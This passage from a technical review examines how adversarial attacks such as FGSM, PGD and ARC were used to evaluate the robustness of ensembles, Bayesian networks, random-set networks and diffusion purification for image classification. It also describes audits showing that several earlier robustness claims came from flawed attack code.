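Strauss and colleagues also ran an iterative attack with eight small steps and smaller budgets, 0.2 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. It reduced a single MNIST network's accuracy to 9.1%. The MNIST ensemble whose members had different initial weights was 65.2% accurate when the attack used one member's gradient and 88.8% accurate when it used the average gradient. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of ensemble scored 52.3% and 68.3%. An attack that uses all ten members' gradients should do at least as well as one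 that uses a single member's, so the higher accuracies reflect a poor attack. The MNIST ensemble's true robust accuracy at this budget is at most 65.2%.

Strauss and colleagues suggest that the members' gradients pull towards different maxima and block one another. The weighting of the gradients may also matter. Let $p_m$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to the correct class and $L_m$ its own loss. The loss of the ensemble's average prediction $\bar p$ has the gradient

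$$\nabla_x(-\log \bar p) = \sum_m \frac{p_m}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla_x L_m$$

whereas the attack gave every $\nabla_x L_m$ the same weight. Suppose an attack on two two-class networks with equally steep logits has pushed the first down to $p = 0.01$ and left the second at 0.99. The first network's loss gradient is then 99 times as large as the second's. An equal average spends almost the whole next step on the network that is already wrong. With the correct weights, both networks contribute equally.

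At the original image, the members usually all give the correct class a high probability, so weighting their gradients equally does little harm to a single FGSM step. Equal weights become a problem only after the first few steps have made some members misclassify the image. This would explain why the average gradient worked better than one member's gradient for FGSM but worse for the iterative attack.

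### Deep ensembles and FGSM as a training tool

Some ensembles use FGSM during training, which makes comparisons harder to interpret. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed what is now the standard recipe for a "deep ensemble". It uses five networks by default, and each can also be trained on FGSM images made with its own gradient. The perturbation is 1% of the input range, compared with 25% for MNIST in 2014 and about 3% for 8/255.

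This step is meant to smooth the predictions around each training image. On MNIST, it improved accuracy and the quality of the predicted probabilities at every ensemble size, and it helped more than random changes of the same size. On photographs of house numbers, it helped a single network slightly, but the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. The main experiments of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used ordinary test images and images from unfamiliar classes, not attacked ones. They support the claim that deep ensembles give better probabilities on such images, but they are not evidence that these ensembles resist FGSM.

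Two influential comparisons left deep ensembles out of their attack tests because of the FGSM step. One was *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a more flexible form of variational inference. On attacked MNIST digits, Monte Carlo dropout seemed to have the best accuracy, but its average probability for the top class stayed above 0.7. The new method's accuracy fell almost immediately to near random guessing, while its entropy rose almost to the maximum. On photographs from the first five classes of CIFAR-10, every method was overconfident.

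The other comparison, *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), introduced a single network that estimates the evidence for each class. The paper computed each model's FGSM attacks from that model's own weights. Dropout again had the highest accuracy on attacked MNIST digits but was overconfident in all its predictions, while the evidential network was less accurate but had more appropriate uncertainty.

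The ranking in these tests therefore depends on whether the aim is to classify correctly or to avoid confident errors. A model that guesses at random and gives all ten digits equal probabilities makes no confident errors, but its robust accuracy is only about 10%. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) also found that dropout networks averaging ten random passes classified attacked MNIST digits more accurately than a deterministic network of the same design.

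### The high scores of Bayesian networks

Carbone and colleagues tested their theory that the loss gradient vanishes when averaged over a Bayesian network's posterior. For each of 500 test images, they averaged the gradient over 250 networks drawn from the posterior and used the result for FGSM and 15-step PGD, with a budget of 0.1. As a control, they moved each pixel up or down by 0.1 at random. The table gives the accuracies in percent.

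| Data and inference method | Random signs | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 85.0 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| MNIST, variational | 95.6 | 93.6 | 93.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 81.2 | 84.8 | 82.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 74.4 | 83.4 | 91.6 |

The random control shows that these networks are less robust than their MNIST accuracies of 94–97% under attack suggest. It alters each pixel according to a coin toss, within the same budget as FGSM, and it exposed errors that the gradient attacks missed. The HMC network's robust accuracy on these digits therefore can't exceed 85.0%, although its accuracy under FGSM was 96.0%. For the variational network on Fashion-MNIST, the limit is 74.4%, although its accuracy under PGD was 91.6%.

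These results are good evidence for the theory but poor evidence for robustness, because the errors remain. The perturbation limit on MNIST was 0.1, a third of the usual 0.3, so the test provides little evidence about larger perturbations. Later re-evaluations dispute the Bayesian figures.

Carbone and colleagues then trained more than 1,000 networks of different sizes and settings and compared their accuracy with their resistance to FGSM, measured by how little the attack changed the predicted probabilities. Among deterministic networks with high accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to be less resistant. Among HMC networks, the more accurate ones tended to be more resistant, as did the wider ones. The pattern was less clear for variational networks, and in some tests the more accurate ones were less resistant, as with deterministic networks.

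The attack budget differed between the three training methods, so the trends within each method are comparable but the levels of resistance are not. The positive trend for HMC may arise because larger, more accurate HMC networks have fewer errors near each image, or because their average gradients are closer to zero and therefore less useful to FGSM. Carbone and colleagues' theory predicts smaller gradients, but an experiment with FGSM alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

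The published supplement to their paper adds a deep ensemble of 100 networks. On 1,000 MNIST digits, the accuracies in percent were:

| Model | Ordinary digits | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic network | 97.7 | 21.2 | 1.5 |
| Ensemble of 100 networks | 99.4 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| Bayesian network, variational | 96.1 | 90.0 | 89.8 |

The ensemble was the most accurate model on ordinary digits but did no better than the single network under attack. Averaging a hundred networks with different initial weights did not remove the errors or cancel the gradient that leads to them. This result agrees with the 2014 test of twelve networks but not with the gains that Strauss and colleagues measured. The benefit of an ensemble under FGSM therefore seems to depend on the type of network and the data.

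The supplement doesn't establish why the Bayesian network scored so much higher. Differences among its sampled networks may have removed errors, or only made them harder to find with the average gradient. Testing the Bayesian network on the images that fooled the ensemble would help distinguish these explanations, since the changes to those images don't depend on the Bayesian network's gradient.

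### Attacks made on a different network

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks* (2021), Pang, Cheng and colleagues ran a test of this kind, although they described part of it as a white-box evaluation. They trained a deterministic network and several Bayesian networks on images of German traffic signs and on satellite images with or without an aircraft. All the networks were based on the VGG-16 design. Some of the Bayesian networks had random weights in every layer, and others had them only in the final classification layers.

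They computed every attack on the deterministic network and tested all the models on the altered images. The attack was therefore white-box only for the deterministic network and was a transfer attack for the Bayesian ones. The table gives percent accuracy at a budget of 0.10, with ranges across the Bayesian inference methods.

| Model | Traffic signs, FGSM | Traffic signs, PGD | Aircraft, FGSM | Aircraft, PGD |
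|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, source of the attack | 28.8 | 2.4 | 45.4 | 1.8 |
| Bayesian, final layers only | 53.4–57.1 | 73.1–76.8 | 55.8–62.8 | 20.7–25.2 |
| Bayesian, all layers | 58.9–60.0 | 77.9–78.8 | 57.7–58.5 | 24.5–28.4 |

On traffic signs, PGD did far more damage than FGSM to the deterministic network but less damage to the Bayesian ones. This makes sense for a transfer attack, because PGD's repeated steps can fit a change so closely to the source network that it works less well on others. On the aircraft images, PGD's changes transferred much better and reduced the Bayesian networks to 21–28% accuracy, below the about 50% expected from random guessing between two equally common classes.

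The experiment also lacks an essential control, a second deterministic network trained from different initial weights. That network would probably also have done better than the one used to generate the attack. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of Bayesian averaging from the effect of being a different network. The Bayesian networks' advantage also shrank with larger perturbations. At 0.15 on traffic signs, FGSM reduced accuracy to 28.3% for the deterministic network and 39.9–42.8% for the Bayesian networks.

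Pang and colleagues' results apply to an attacker who can't see the Bayesian model and has to use an ordinary substitute. They don't show how the model would fare against an attacker who can sample its weights.

### Random-set networks

A random-set network is designed to represent uncertainty without averaging several networks. *Random-Set Neural Networks* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2023) replaces the usual output of one probability per class with a belief value for each of several sets of classes. The model is still a single deterministic network and predicts in one pass.

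Ten classes have 1,023 possible non-empty sets, so the network uses only the ten single classes and 20 larger sets, chosen because their classes overlap most in the features of another trained network. During training, the target for a set is 1 if it contains the correct class and 0 otherwise. The belief in a set $A$ is the total mass, or evidence, assigned to $A$ and to all the smaller sets inside it:

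$$\mathrm{Bel}(A) = \sum_{B\subseteq A} m(B)$$

Inverting this formula recovers the masses from the network's outputs. To get an ordinary probability for class $c$, the method divides the mass of each set equally among its members:

$$P(c) = \sum_{A\ni c}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}$$

Suppose the network assigns a mass of 0.5 to "cat", 0.4 to the set "cat or dog" and 0.1 to "truck". The final probabilities are 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for truck. Depending on how the shared 0.4 is divided, the probability of cat could be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9. The width of this range, 0.4, is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. An ordinary softmax output could give the same three probabilities but not the range.

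Manchingal and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two MNIST digits altered by FGSM with perturbation budgets of 0.05 and 0.01. A standard network misclassified them with 99.01% and 96.74% confidence, while the random-set network's confidence was 32.59% and 48.25%. Two examples are too few to establish how common such cases are.

Their accuracy tests cover far more images. They compared the random-set network with a standard network, a Bayesian network that uses a form of the Laplace approximation, and an "epistemic neural network", which they class as an ensemble method. The attack tests did not include a deep ensemble. PGD took ten steps of 1/255. These are the accuracies in percent:

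| Data and attack | ε | Standard | Random-set | Bayesian | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, none | 0 | 99.12 | 99.71 | 99.58 | 99.07 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.01 | 94.82 | 95.84 | 98.64 | 92.98 |
| MNIST, FGSM | 0.05 | 32.43 | 89.72 | 34.25 | 9.47 |
| MNIST, PGD | 0.05 | 6.58 | 89.02 | 13.64 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, none | 0 | 92.08 | 93.53 | 89.95 | 91.55 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.005 | 41.54 | 63.42 | 23.95 | 62.29 |
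| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 0.03 | 5.81 | 61.53 | 5.96 | 16.39 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.005 | 23.82 | 60.23 | 6.28 | 33.95 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 0.03 | 0.00 | 59.97 | 0.59 | 0.02 |

Under FGSM, the Bayesian network did better than the standard one on MNIST at small budgets, but not on CIFAR-10. The epistemic network did worse than the standard one on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10. Manchingal and colleagues specify the loss they attacked for the standard and random-set networks, but not how they computed gradients for the Bayesian and epistemic networks, so the comparison may understate or overstate the damage.

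The random-set network's accuracy follows a suspicious pattern, although the network seems much more robust than the other three. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a budget of 0.005, little more than one brightness level, reduced its accuracy from 93.53% to 60.23%. Increasing the budget to 0.02 reduced accuracy by only another 0.26 points, to 59.97%, and it stayed at exactly that figure up to a budget of 0.05. (The last increase, from 0.04 to 0.05, could hardly have mattered, since ten steps of 1/255 move a pixel by at most 0.039.) A truly robust network would normally lose little accuracy at the smallest budget and more as the budget grew.

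Manchingal and colleagues explain the result by saying that when the network is correct and very confident, the loss and its gradient are zero, so the image "does not get perturbed". Manchingal's later thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the tables and this explanation but describes the network as classifying images correctly despite the perturbations. If the gradient is exactly zero, there are no perturbations, as with the rescaled linear classifier.

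On those images, the test therefore measures ordinary accuracy. If this explanation is right, the network shows gradient masking, and the attack never tested it on the images that make it look robust. The explanation also fits the flat accuracy on CIFAR-10. If about 60% of the test images had a zero gradient, PGD could not change them at any budget. At the smallest budget in the table, PGD fooled the network on almost all the other correctly classified images, so the random-set network was apparently no more robust than the others where the attack had a gradient to follow.

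A simple test would be to show the random-set network the images that fooled the standard network. An attacker could also start PGD from a random point or attack the values that enter the final sigmoid functions, where very confident outputs don't flatten the gradient. The published comparison with FGSM and PGD includes none of these tests.

Manchingal and colleagues also tested the networks with random noise, which does not depend on the gradient. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 on MNIST, the Bayesian network was 95.26% accurate, the epistemic network 90.76%, the random-set network 85.36% and the standard network 79.08%. At 0.5, the random-set network led with 68.33%, against 58–62% for the others. These differences are much smaller than the 55-point lead over the Bayesian network under FGSM at a budget of 0.05. Random noise is no substitute for an attack, but these results show no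 sign of the near-immunity seen under FGSM.

### What a one-step comparison can establish

When an FGSM attack succeeds, it shows conclusively that the network can be fooled on that image. The poor results of the 2014 ensemble and the hundred-network ensemble are therefore reliable, and a stronger attack could only make them worse. High scores, such as the random-set network's 61.53%, are only upper limits on robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more images.

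FGSM can also rank models in the wrong order. A model with 60% accuracy under FGSM may be less robust than one with 20%, because the attack may have missed more of the first model's errors. Averaging predictions and saturated outputs both change the gradient that FGSM uses, so there is no reason to expect the attack to miss the same share of errors in every kind of model.

FGSM measures how a model responds to an attack that needs a single gradient calculation, which is useful if the attacker has time for only one. More recent work on Bayesian networks tends to use a wider range of attacks. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025), for example, tests variational networks with a single gradient step, 50-step PGD, an attack that maximises the entropy of the prediction, and PGD+, which comes from Feng and colleagues' work on Bayesian networks.

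## Re-evaluations with attacks that account for averaging and randomness

Most of the robustness reported for averaged and random networks disappears when the attack targets the quantity the model uses to decide. Bayesian networks that had kept more than 90% accuracy under FGSM and PGD fell to a few per cent under a corrected PGD attack, and random mixtures lost their advantage over single networks. Diffusion purification, which cleans an image with a random process before it is classified, is harder to judge because its robust accuracy depends on whether the attacker may know the random draw in advance.

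### Which gradient to follow

A model that averages makes its decision from the predictive mean, so an attacker should raise the loss of that mean. For FGSM, Feng and colleagues write the rule as

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p(x, w_m),\; y\Bigr)\right)$$

The attacker draws $M$ sets of weights, averages the predicted probabilities, computes one loss from the average and differentiates it. PGD repeats this at every step with newly drawn weights. Feng and colleagues trace this method to expectation over transformation, a technique that Athalye and colleagues published in 2018 for attacking random models.

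Carbone and colleagues instead computed a separate loss gradient for each sampled network and averaged the gradients. That raises the mean of the losses, which is never smaller than the loss of the mean prediction, because the negative logarithm is convex:

$$-\log\Bigl(\tfrac1M\sum_m p_m\Bigr) \;\le\; \tfrac1M\sum_m\bigl(-\log p_m\bigr)$$

The difference between the two can cause an attack to choose the wrong change to an image. Suppose three networks correctly assign an image to class A, one of two possible classes. One change lowers a single network's probability for A to one in a million and leaves the other two at 0.95. Another change lowers all three to 0.40.

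| Change | Mean of the three losses | Mean probability of A | Loss of the mean | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fools one network completely | 4.64 | 0.63 | 0.46 | Correct |
| Fools all three slightly | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 | Wrong |

An attack that maximises the networks' mean loss selects the harmless change, because one network's loss can grow without limit even when the others outvote it.

Researchers use the name "expectation over transformation" for several of these methods, some of which average the losses, some the probabilities and some the logits. Results reported under that name may therefore come from the weaker version.

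### The 2024 audit of Bayesian networks

Feng and colleagues examined the public code behind the high scores of the Bayesian networks by Carbone and colleagues and found three faults. The code averaged gradients instead of predictions. It also applied the softmax function twice, because standard attack software expects logits and a Bayesian network returns probabilities. With ten classes, a second softmax turns a probability of 100% into 23%, so the loss can vary only between 1.46 and 2.46. Finally, the logits were so large that numerical overflow made the gradient exactly zero for many images.

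The overflow probably caused most of the error in the FGSM test. The sampled networks mostly agree on an unaltered image, so averaging their gradients gives nearly the same direction as the correct rule, and FGSM ignores the gradient's size unless it is zero. Feng and colleagues give only the combined effect of their corrections, so the overflow's share is an inference. They divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network. The table gives MNIST accuracy in percent.

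| Inference method | FGSM, reported | FGSM, corrected | PGD, reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 96.0 | 11.6 | 97.0 | 2.2 |
| Variational | 93.6 | 51.5 | 93.8 | 0.1 |

Even with the faults removed, FGSM made the variational network look far more robust than the HMC network, although PGD defeated both.

The reported and corrected figures are not strictly comparable, however, because Feng and colleagues state a budget of 0.3 for their corrected PGD attack, compared with 0.1 in the original test. Some of the drop may come from the larger budget.

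They also re-tested a Bayesian network that Jiaru Zhang and colleagues had trained in 2021 with an extra penalty meant to make it robust. The original attack code took the gradient from one randomly drawn network. Its step size was so large that every PGD step moved each pixel to the edge of the budget, so PGD could not carry out the gradual search that makes it effective. At a budget of 0.3, correcting the attack reduced the network's accuracy from 25.3% to 8.6% under FGSM and from 3.6% to almost zero under PGD.

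For their own comparison, Feng and colleagues trained Bayesian networks with four methods. Three were HMC, Monte Carlo dropout and standard variational inference. The fourth, function-space variational inference, fits a distribution over the network's outputs instead of treating the weights as the main object, and it was among the best methods for estimating uncertainty. The attacks used ten draws of the weights per step, and the models averaged 100 draws to predict. These are the accuracies in percent for a small convolutional network on the first two datasets and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the usual budgets of 0.3, 0.1 and 8/255:

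| Model | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, PGD | Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | Fashion-MNIST, PGD | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 37.2 | 1.1 | 34.7 | 8.0 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| HMC | 21.4 | 0.6 | 32.8 | 6.7 | – | – |
| Dropout | 10.2 | 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.4 | 26.5 | 4.2 |
| Variational | 2.6 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 5.5 | 37.2 | 5.3 |
| Function-space | 41.9 | 0.6 | 23.9 | 5.5 | 43.9 | 5.2 |

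Under FGSM on CIFAR-10, every Bayesian method appears to help, with the best one nearly doubling robust accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the same attack supports the opposite conclusion. Under PGD, the differences almost vanish, and every model does worse than the 10% expected from guessing. Feng and colleagues did not tune their attacks to reach zero accuracy, but they think this would be possible.

Every model fails at these budgets, so the test can't reveal a modest advantage at smaller ones. Feng and colleagues therefore repeated it over a range of smaller budgets, with different priors, learning rates and training times. They again found no marked advantage for Bayesian networks. Accuracy at small budgets also varied substantially with the random seed and the settings, so a comparison of one Bayesian network with one ordinary network can favour either. The choice of budget affects rankings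 outside Bayesian work too. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) varied the size of an $\ell_2$ budget and found that 17 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places.

### What the audit leaves open

Feng and colleagues explicitly accept the theory of vanishing gradients for infinitely wide networks, but they dispute that it explains anything about the finite networks in the experiments. The theorem can be correct even if a network is broken, because it concerns the average gradient at the image and the errors lie a short distance away.

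The HMC results from Feng and colleagues deserve some caution. The settings they describe take 20 small steps for each of 200 samples, or 4,000 steps in all, and discard the first 100 samples. Izmailov and colleagues needed tens of thousands of passes through the data for a single sample. A short run may explore only a small part of the posterior, so its samples may be more alike than they should be. The convolutional network also had only about 100,000 parameters, and Feng and colleagues leave open how larger HMC networks would behave. But a 2021 thesis by Arno Blaas, which they credit with the first negative result, found no difference in robustness between HMC and ordinary networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

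The main evidence for Bayesian networks comes from further tests by Bortolussi and colleagues, who attacked networks with one hidden layer of 512 units. They used attack budgets of 0.1 on MNIST and 0.05 on Fashion-MNIST. The table gives accuracy on ordinary images and the percentage of test images that withstood each attack. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that causes an error.

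| Data and training | Ordinary images | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.4 | 37.6 | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| MNIST, variational | 97.4 | 62.3 | 50.8 | 51.2 |
| MNIST, HMC | 91.4 | 87.6 | 86.4 | 85.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | 89.1 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 43.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational | 86.2 | 62.2 | 58.1 | 58.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 82.8 | 66.1 | 63.9 | 65.0 |

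The attacks used the average of 50 separate gradients, so they share at least one of the faults that Feng and colleagues identified. Something other than averaging could also explain the HMC network's high scores. It was seven points less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered digits, which suggests that its prior kept it from fitting the data closely. Blaas and Roberts found in 2021 that a narrow prior makes a variational network's output change more slowly with the image, which improves robustness but lowers accuracy. A single network with a strong penalty on its weights might behave the same way, but Bortolussi and colleagues did not include one in this comparison.

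They also ran ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. It changes one pixel $i$ slightly in each direction, compares the two losses and estimates the slope:

$$g_i \approx \frac{L(x+h e_i)-L(x-h e_i)}{2h}$$

Here $e_i$ selects the pixel and $h$ is a small number. ZOO did much less damage to the Bayesian networks than to the ordinary ones. Bortolussi and colleagues chose it because others had found it effective against networks with hidden or vanishing gradients.

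ZOO works when the software returns a wrong gradient but the output still responds to the image. If the output is saturated, the two losses ZOO compares are equal after rounding, and it estimates a slope of zero, just as backpropagation does. ZOO would also fail if the average were truly flat around the image, even with misclassified images nearby. Bortolussi and colleagues suggest that vanishing gradients may protect against some gradient-free attacks. Another weakness of the comparison is that it reused the settings of their earlier FGSM experiment, in which the attack budget differed between training methods.

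Feng and colleagues ran only gradient-based attacks, so they did not repeat the ZOO test, but they recommend a check that would help settle the matter. When a Bayesian network seems to resist, an evaluator should fix one or several draws of its weights, attack the resulting deterministic network and test the altered images on the full model.

### Attacking a mixture that picks one network

The rule for averaging models can fail when a model picks one of its networks at random for each prediction. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* uses linear classifiers to explain why. An attack on the average loss sums the members' gradients, so it follows the gradient of an "auxiliary" classifier that may not resemble any member.

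In a simple example, a mixture chooses with equal probability between two linear classifiers whose weight vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. An image lies 0.8 from each decision boundary, and the attacker can move it by an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 1. A full step directly towards one boundary crosses it, so the mixture is wrong half the time. The gradient of the average loss points midway between the directions to the two boundaries, and a full step along it moves the image only 0.71 towards each, so both classifiers remain correct.

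The average loss is nevertheless higher after the useless step (0.65) than after the one that causes errors (0.58). Running PGD for longer would not help, because it maximises the wrong quantity. In experiments with a mixture of two ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, PGD on the average loss left an accuracy of 61.1%. Adding a random start and ten restarts made the attack slightly less effective, leaving an accuracy of 63.0%.

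Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC for ensembles that pick one member at random for each prediction. ARC goes through the members one at a time, starting with the one most likely to be picked. For each member, it approximates the decision boundaries as planes and finds the nearest. It adds a step towards that boundary to the current perturbation and rescales the result to fit the budget. It keeps the new perturbation only if the ensemble's expected accuracy doesn't rise.

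For two-class linear classifiers, ARC provably finds a harmful change whenever one exists and all members start out correct. PGD on the average loss has no such guarantee, and neither does ARC on deep networks, where it repeats the procedure in steps.

The re-tested mixtures, proposed by Pinot and colleagues, combine an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on attacks against the first. The mixture uses the first network about 90% of the time. The table gives accuracy in percent under attacks with a max-norm budget of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet.

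| Data | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Mixture, PGD on average loss | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 53.55 | 49.01 | 65.99 | 52.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66 | 42.36 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29 | 18.36 | 33.37 | 17.45 |
| ImageNet | 24.33 | 21.03 | 35.92 | 19.54 |

The apparent gain of about 11 to 15 points disappears. Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that the mixtures are less robust than a single network, but their main comparison uses PGD to attack the single network and ARC to attack the mixture. When ARC attacks both, the mixture is only one or two points worse on three datasets and is three points better on the house-numbers dataset.

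Even that lead seems to be an artefact. An attacker can always fool the second network, so choosing the better target for each image limits the mixture's accuracy to about 49%, the same as the single network's. ARC must therefore have missed some errors too.

### Ensembles trained to disagree

Several training methods are designed to keep ensemble members from making the same errors. ADP trains members to distribute probability differently across the wrong classes. DVERGE trains them to rely on different non-robust features. TRS keeps each member's loss smooth and makes the members' input gradients point in different directions. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, Tramèr and colleagues broke ADP in 2020 with attacks adapted to it.

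Dbouk and Shanbhag took sets of three ResNet-20 networks trained with each method and selected one network at random to classify the images. Each of the three DVERGE networks classified about 87% of the images correctly when the attack had targeted one of the others, which is what DVERGE training is designed to achieve. However, none had any robustness to an attack on itself. The same pattern broadly held for ADP and TRS.

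At 8/255, the DVERGE mixture was 43.36% accurate under PGD on the average loss, similar to a single adversarially trained ResNet-20. ARC reduced the mixture's accuracy to 14.88%. ARC was also stronger than PGD against ADP, and much stronger against TRS. Making the models' gradients dissimilar seems to weaken the average-loss attack, because gradients that point in different directions cancel when summed.

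These re-tests didn't average the members' outputs, as an ensemble usually does to make a prediction. But the DVERGE result also limits how well majority voting could have done. An expected accuracy of 14.88% means that, on average, only 0.45 of the three networks were still correct on an attacked image. At least two networks were therefore correct on at most about 22% of the images, and a majority was wrong on the rest. Low transfer between members does not prevent a single change from fooling most of them if the attacker searches for that change directly.

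### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise in many small steps. In 2022, Nie and colleagues used one in a defence called DiffPure. DiffPure adds noise to the incoming image, runs the denoising steps and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The added noise is random, and in the usual version the denoising steps are too, so the same image is processed differently each time.

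Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, trace how estimates of a diffusion-based defense's robustness on CIFAR-10 fell. The original evaluation used AutoAttack with approximate gradients and reported 70.64%. Two later groups used exact gradients or better attacks that averaged over the randomness, and measured 46.84% and 45.83%. Another group fixed the random draw so that the attacker and the classifier used the same one, and measured 16.8%.

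Liu and Wei ran their own tests with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The ImageNet attack skips the costly calculation of gradients through the diffusion model and treats its output as if it were the input. These are the accuracies in percent:

| How the attack treats the randomness | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| New draws at every step | 71.9 | 63.7 |
| Gradients averaged over many draws | 59.3 | 59.0 |
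| One fixed draw, tested with a different fixed draw | 77.4 | 66.3 |
| One fixed draw, tested with the same draw | 23.7 | 29.5 |

They describe the averaged attack as a transfer attack. It computes a change against the average of all possible purifiers and applies it to a single purifier drawn at random. The direction it finds differs greatly from the best direction for that draw, with an average cosine of 0.17 between the two, or an angle of about 80°. The cosine between attacks computed for two different fixed draws was only 0.08.

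Liu and Wei therefore split measured robustness into two parts:

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \text{accuracy with the draw fixed and known} + \text{randomness residual}$$

On CIFAR-10, the first part is 23.7 points. The residual is 48.2 points under the plain attack and 35.6 under the averaged one, so it depends on the attack as well as the model. Across their attacks, the residual shrank as the attack's direction came closer to the best direction for the draw. To explain this, they model the harmful directions around an image as a cap on a sphere, centred on the best attack, and a change causes an error if it falls inside the cap. None of their attacks had a cosine between 0.2 and 1 with the best direction, so we can't tell from their data how quickly the residual would shrink under much better attacks.

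The 23.7 points that remain arise because purification, with the random draw fixed, moves an image and its neighbours to almost the same place. A cloud of altered images with a radius of 1.00 before purification had a radius of 0.24 afterwards, so the classifier received changes about a quarter of their original size. Unexpectedly, purification also moved attacked images further from the clean image, increasing the $\ell_2$ distance from 1.08 to 3.64.

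More noise compresses the cloud further. With the draw fixed, robust accuracy rose from 0.1% after 10 noise steps to 35.3% after 150, but too much noise lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Liu and Wei could predict robust accuracy from the amount of compression and the classifier's own resistance. For the standard process, they predicted 26.0% and measured 23.7%. For a version with deterministic denoising steps, they predicted 10.6% and measured 10.9%. The compression has an effect similar to reducing the attack's budget, and it doesn't rely on hiding the gradient.

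### Whether a defender may count the residual

Liu and Wei class the residual as gradient masking and regard only the fixed-draw figure as genuine. They also note that researchers have long disagreed about how to treat randomness in these evaluations. Part of the disagreement is about what the attacker knows. Let $c(x+\delta,\xi)$ be 1 if the model classifies the altered image correctly with random draw $\xi$, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who must choose the change before the draw can reduce the expected accuracy to the left-hand side of

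$$\min_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_\xi\,[c(x+\delta,\xi)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_\xi\,\bigl[\min_{\delta} c(x+\delta,\xi)\bigr]$$

An attacker who knows the draw can reach the right-hand side. If different draws have different errors, the two sides differ, and a stronger attack can't make them equal. Suppose a model has two equally likely draws, and any change fools at most one of them. An attacker who doesn't know the draw succeeds half the time, while one who does always succeeds. Counting the remaining 50% as robust accuracy is fair if the attacker can't predict the draw.

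The measured residual includes both this gap and errors that the averaged attack failed to find. When robust accuracy fell from 70.64% to about 46%, the attacker found such errors without knowing the draw. A low cosine with the best fixed-draw attack can't show how much of the residual is the gap and how much is missed errors, because for random networks with independent gradients, even a perfectly informed average direction is nearly perpendicular to each network's own. The robust accuracy of a purifier with secret randomness is therefore at or below 46%, and 16.8% would be a lower limit only if the fixed-draw attack had found every error.

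Robustness also depends on how the model is used. A defender who fixes the random seed to make results repeatable loses the residual benefit of randomness against an attacker who learns the seed. Submitting the same image many times can also help an attacker. If every attacked image had a 59.3% chance of surviving one attempt, only 0.5% would survive ten independent attempts. If the same 59.3% of images always survived, resubmitting would gain nothing. The average accuracy doesn't distinguish between these cases.

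When a model averages many draws for each prediction, its output hardly changes from one run to the next, and an attack on the mean targets the model that makes the decision. Feng and colleagues' Bayesian networks worked this way, so their low scores can't be blamed on an attacker with unrealistic knowledge of the random draw.

### Bayesian networks trained on attacks

If Bayesian averaging alone doesn't prevent errors, adversarial training can be added to it. Adv-BNN, a method from 2018, does this by changing the objective of variational inference. Ordinary variational inference looks for a distribution $q$ over the weights that explains the training labels well and stays close to the prior. Adv-BNN replaces each training image $x_i$ with an attacked version $x_i'$:

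$$\max_q\;\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim q}\Bigl[\sum_i \log p(y_i\mid x_i', w)\Bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q\,\Vert\,p\bigr)$$

The last term measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p$. The random weights in Adv-BNN were expected to strengthen the adversarial training. But Feng and colleagues cite a 2019 comment by Roland Zimmermann, who found that Adv-BNN's robustness fell significantly once the attack averaged gradients over the weights. They add that the remaining robustness may come entirely from the adversarial training, which works without a Bayesian element.

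Later methods had related problems. In 2022, Doan and colleagues observed that training a Bayesian network directly on attacked images can make the posterior collapse, so that the sampled networks become nearly identical and averaging their predictions has little effect. They proposed an additional objective to prevent this.

In 2021, Wicker and colleagues trained Bayesian networks to have certified robustness, meaning a proof that no change within a budget alters the prediction. Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in that code as well. For an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.1, accuracy under the faulty attack was 40%. They expect it to be about 6% after correction. These errors affect the measured accuracy under attack and don't in themselves invalidate a proof.

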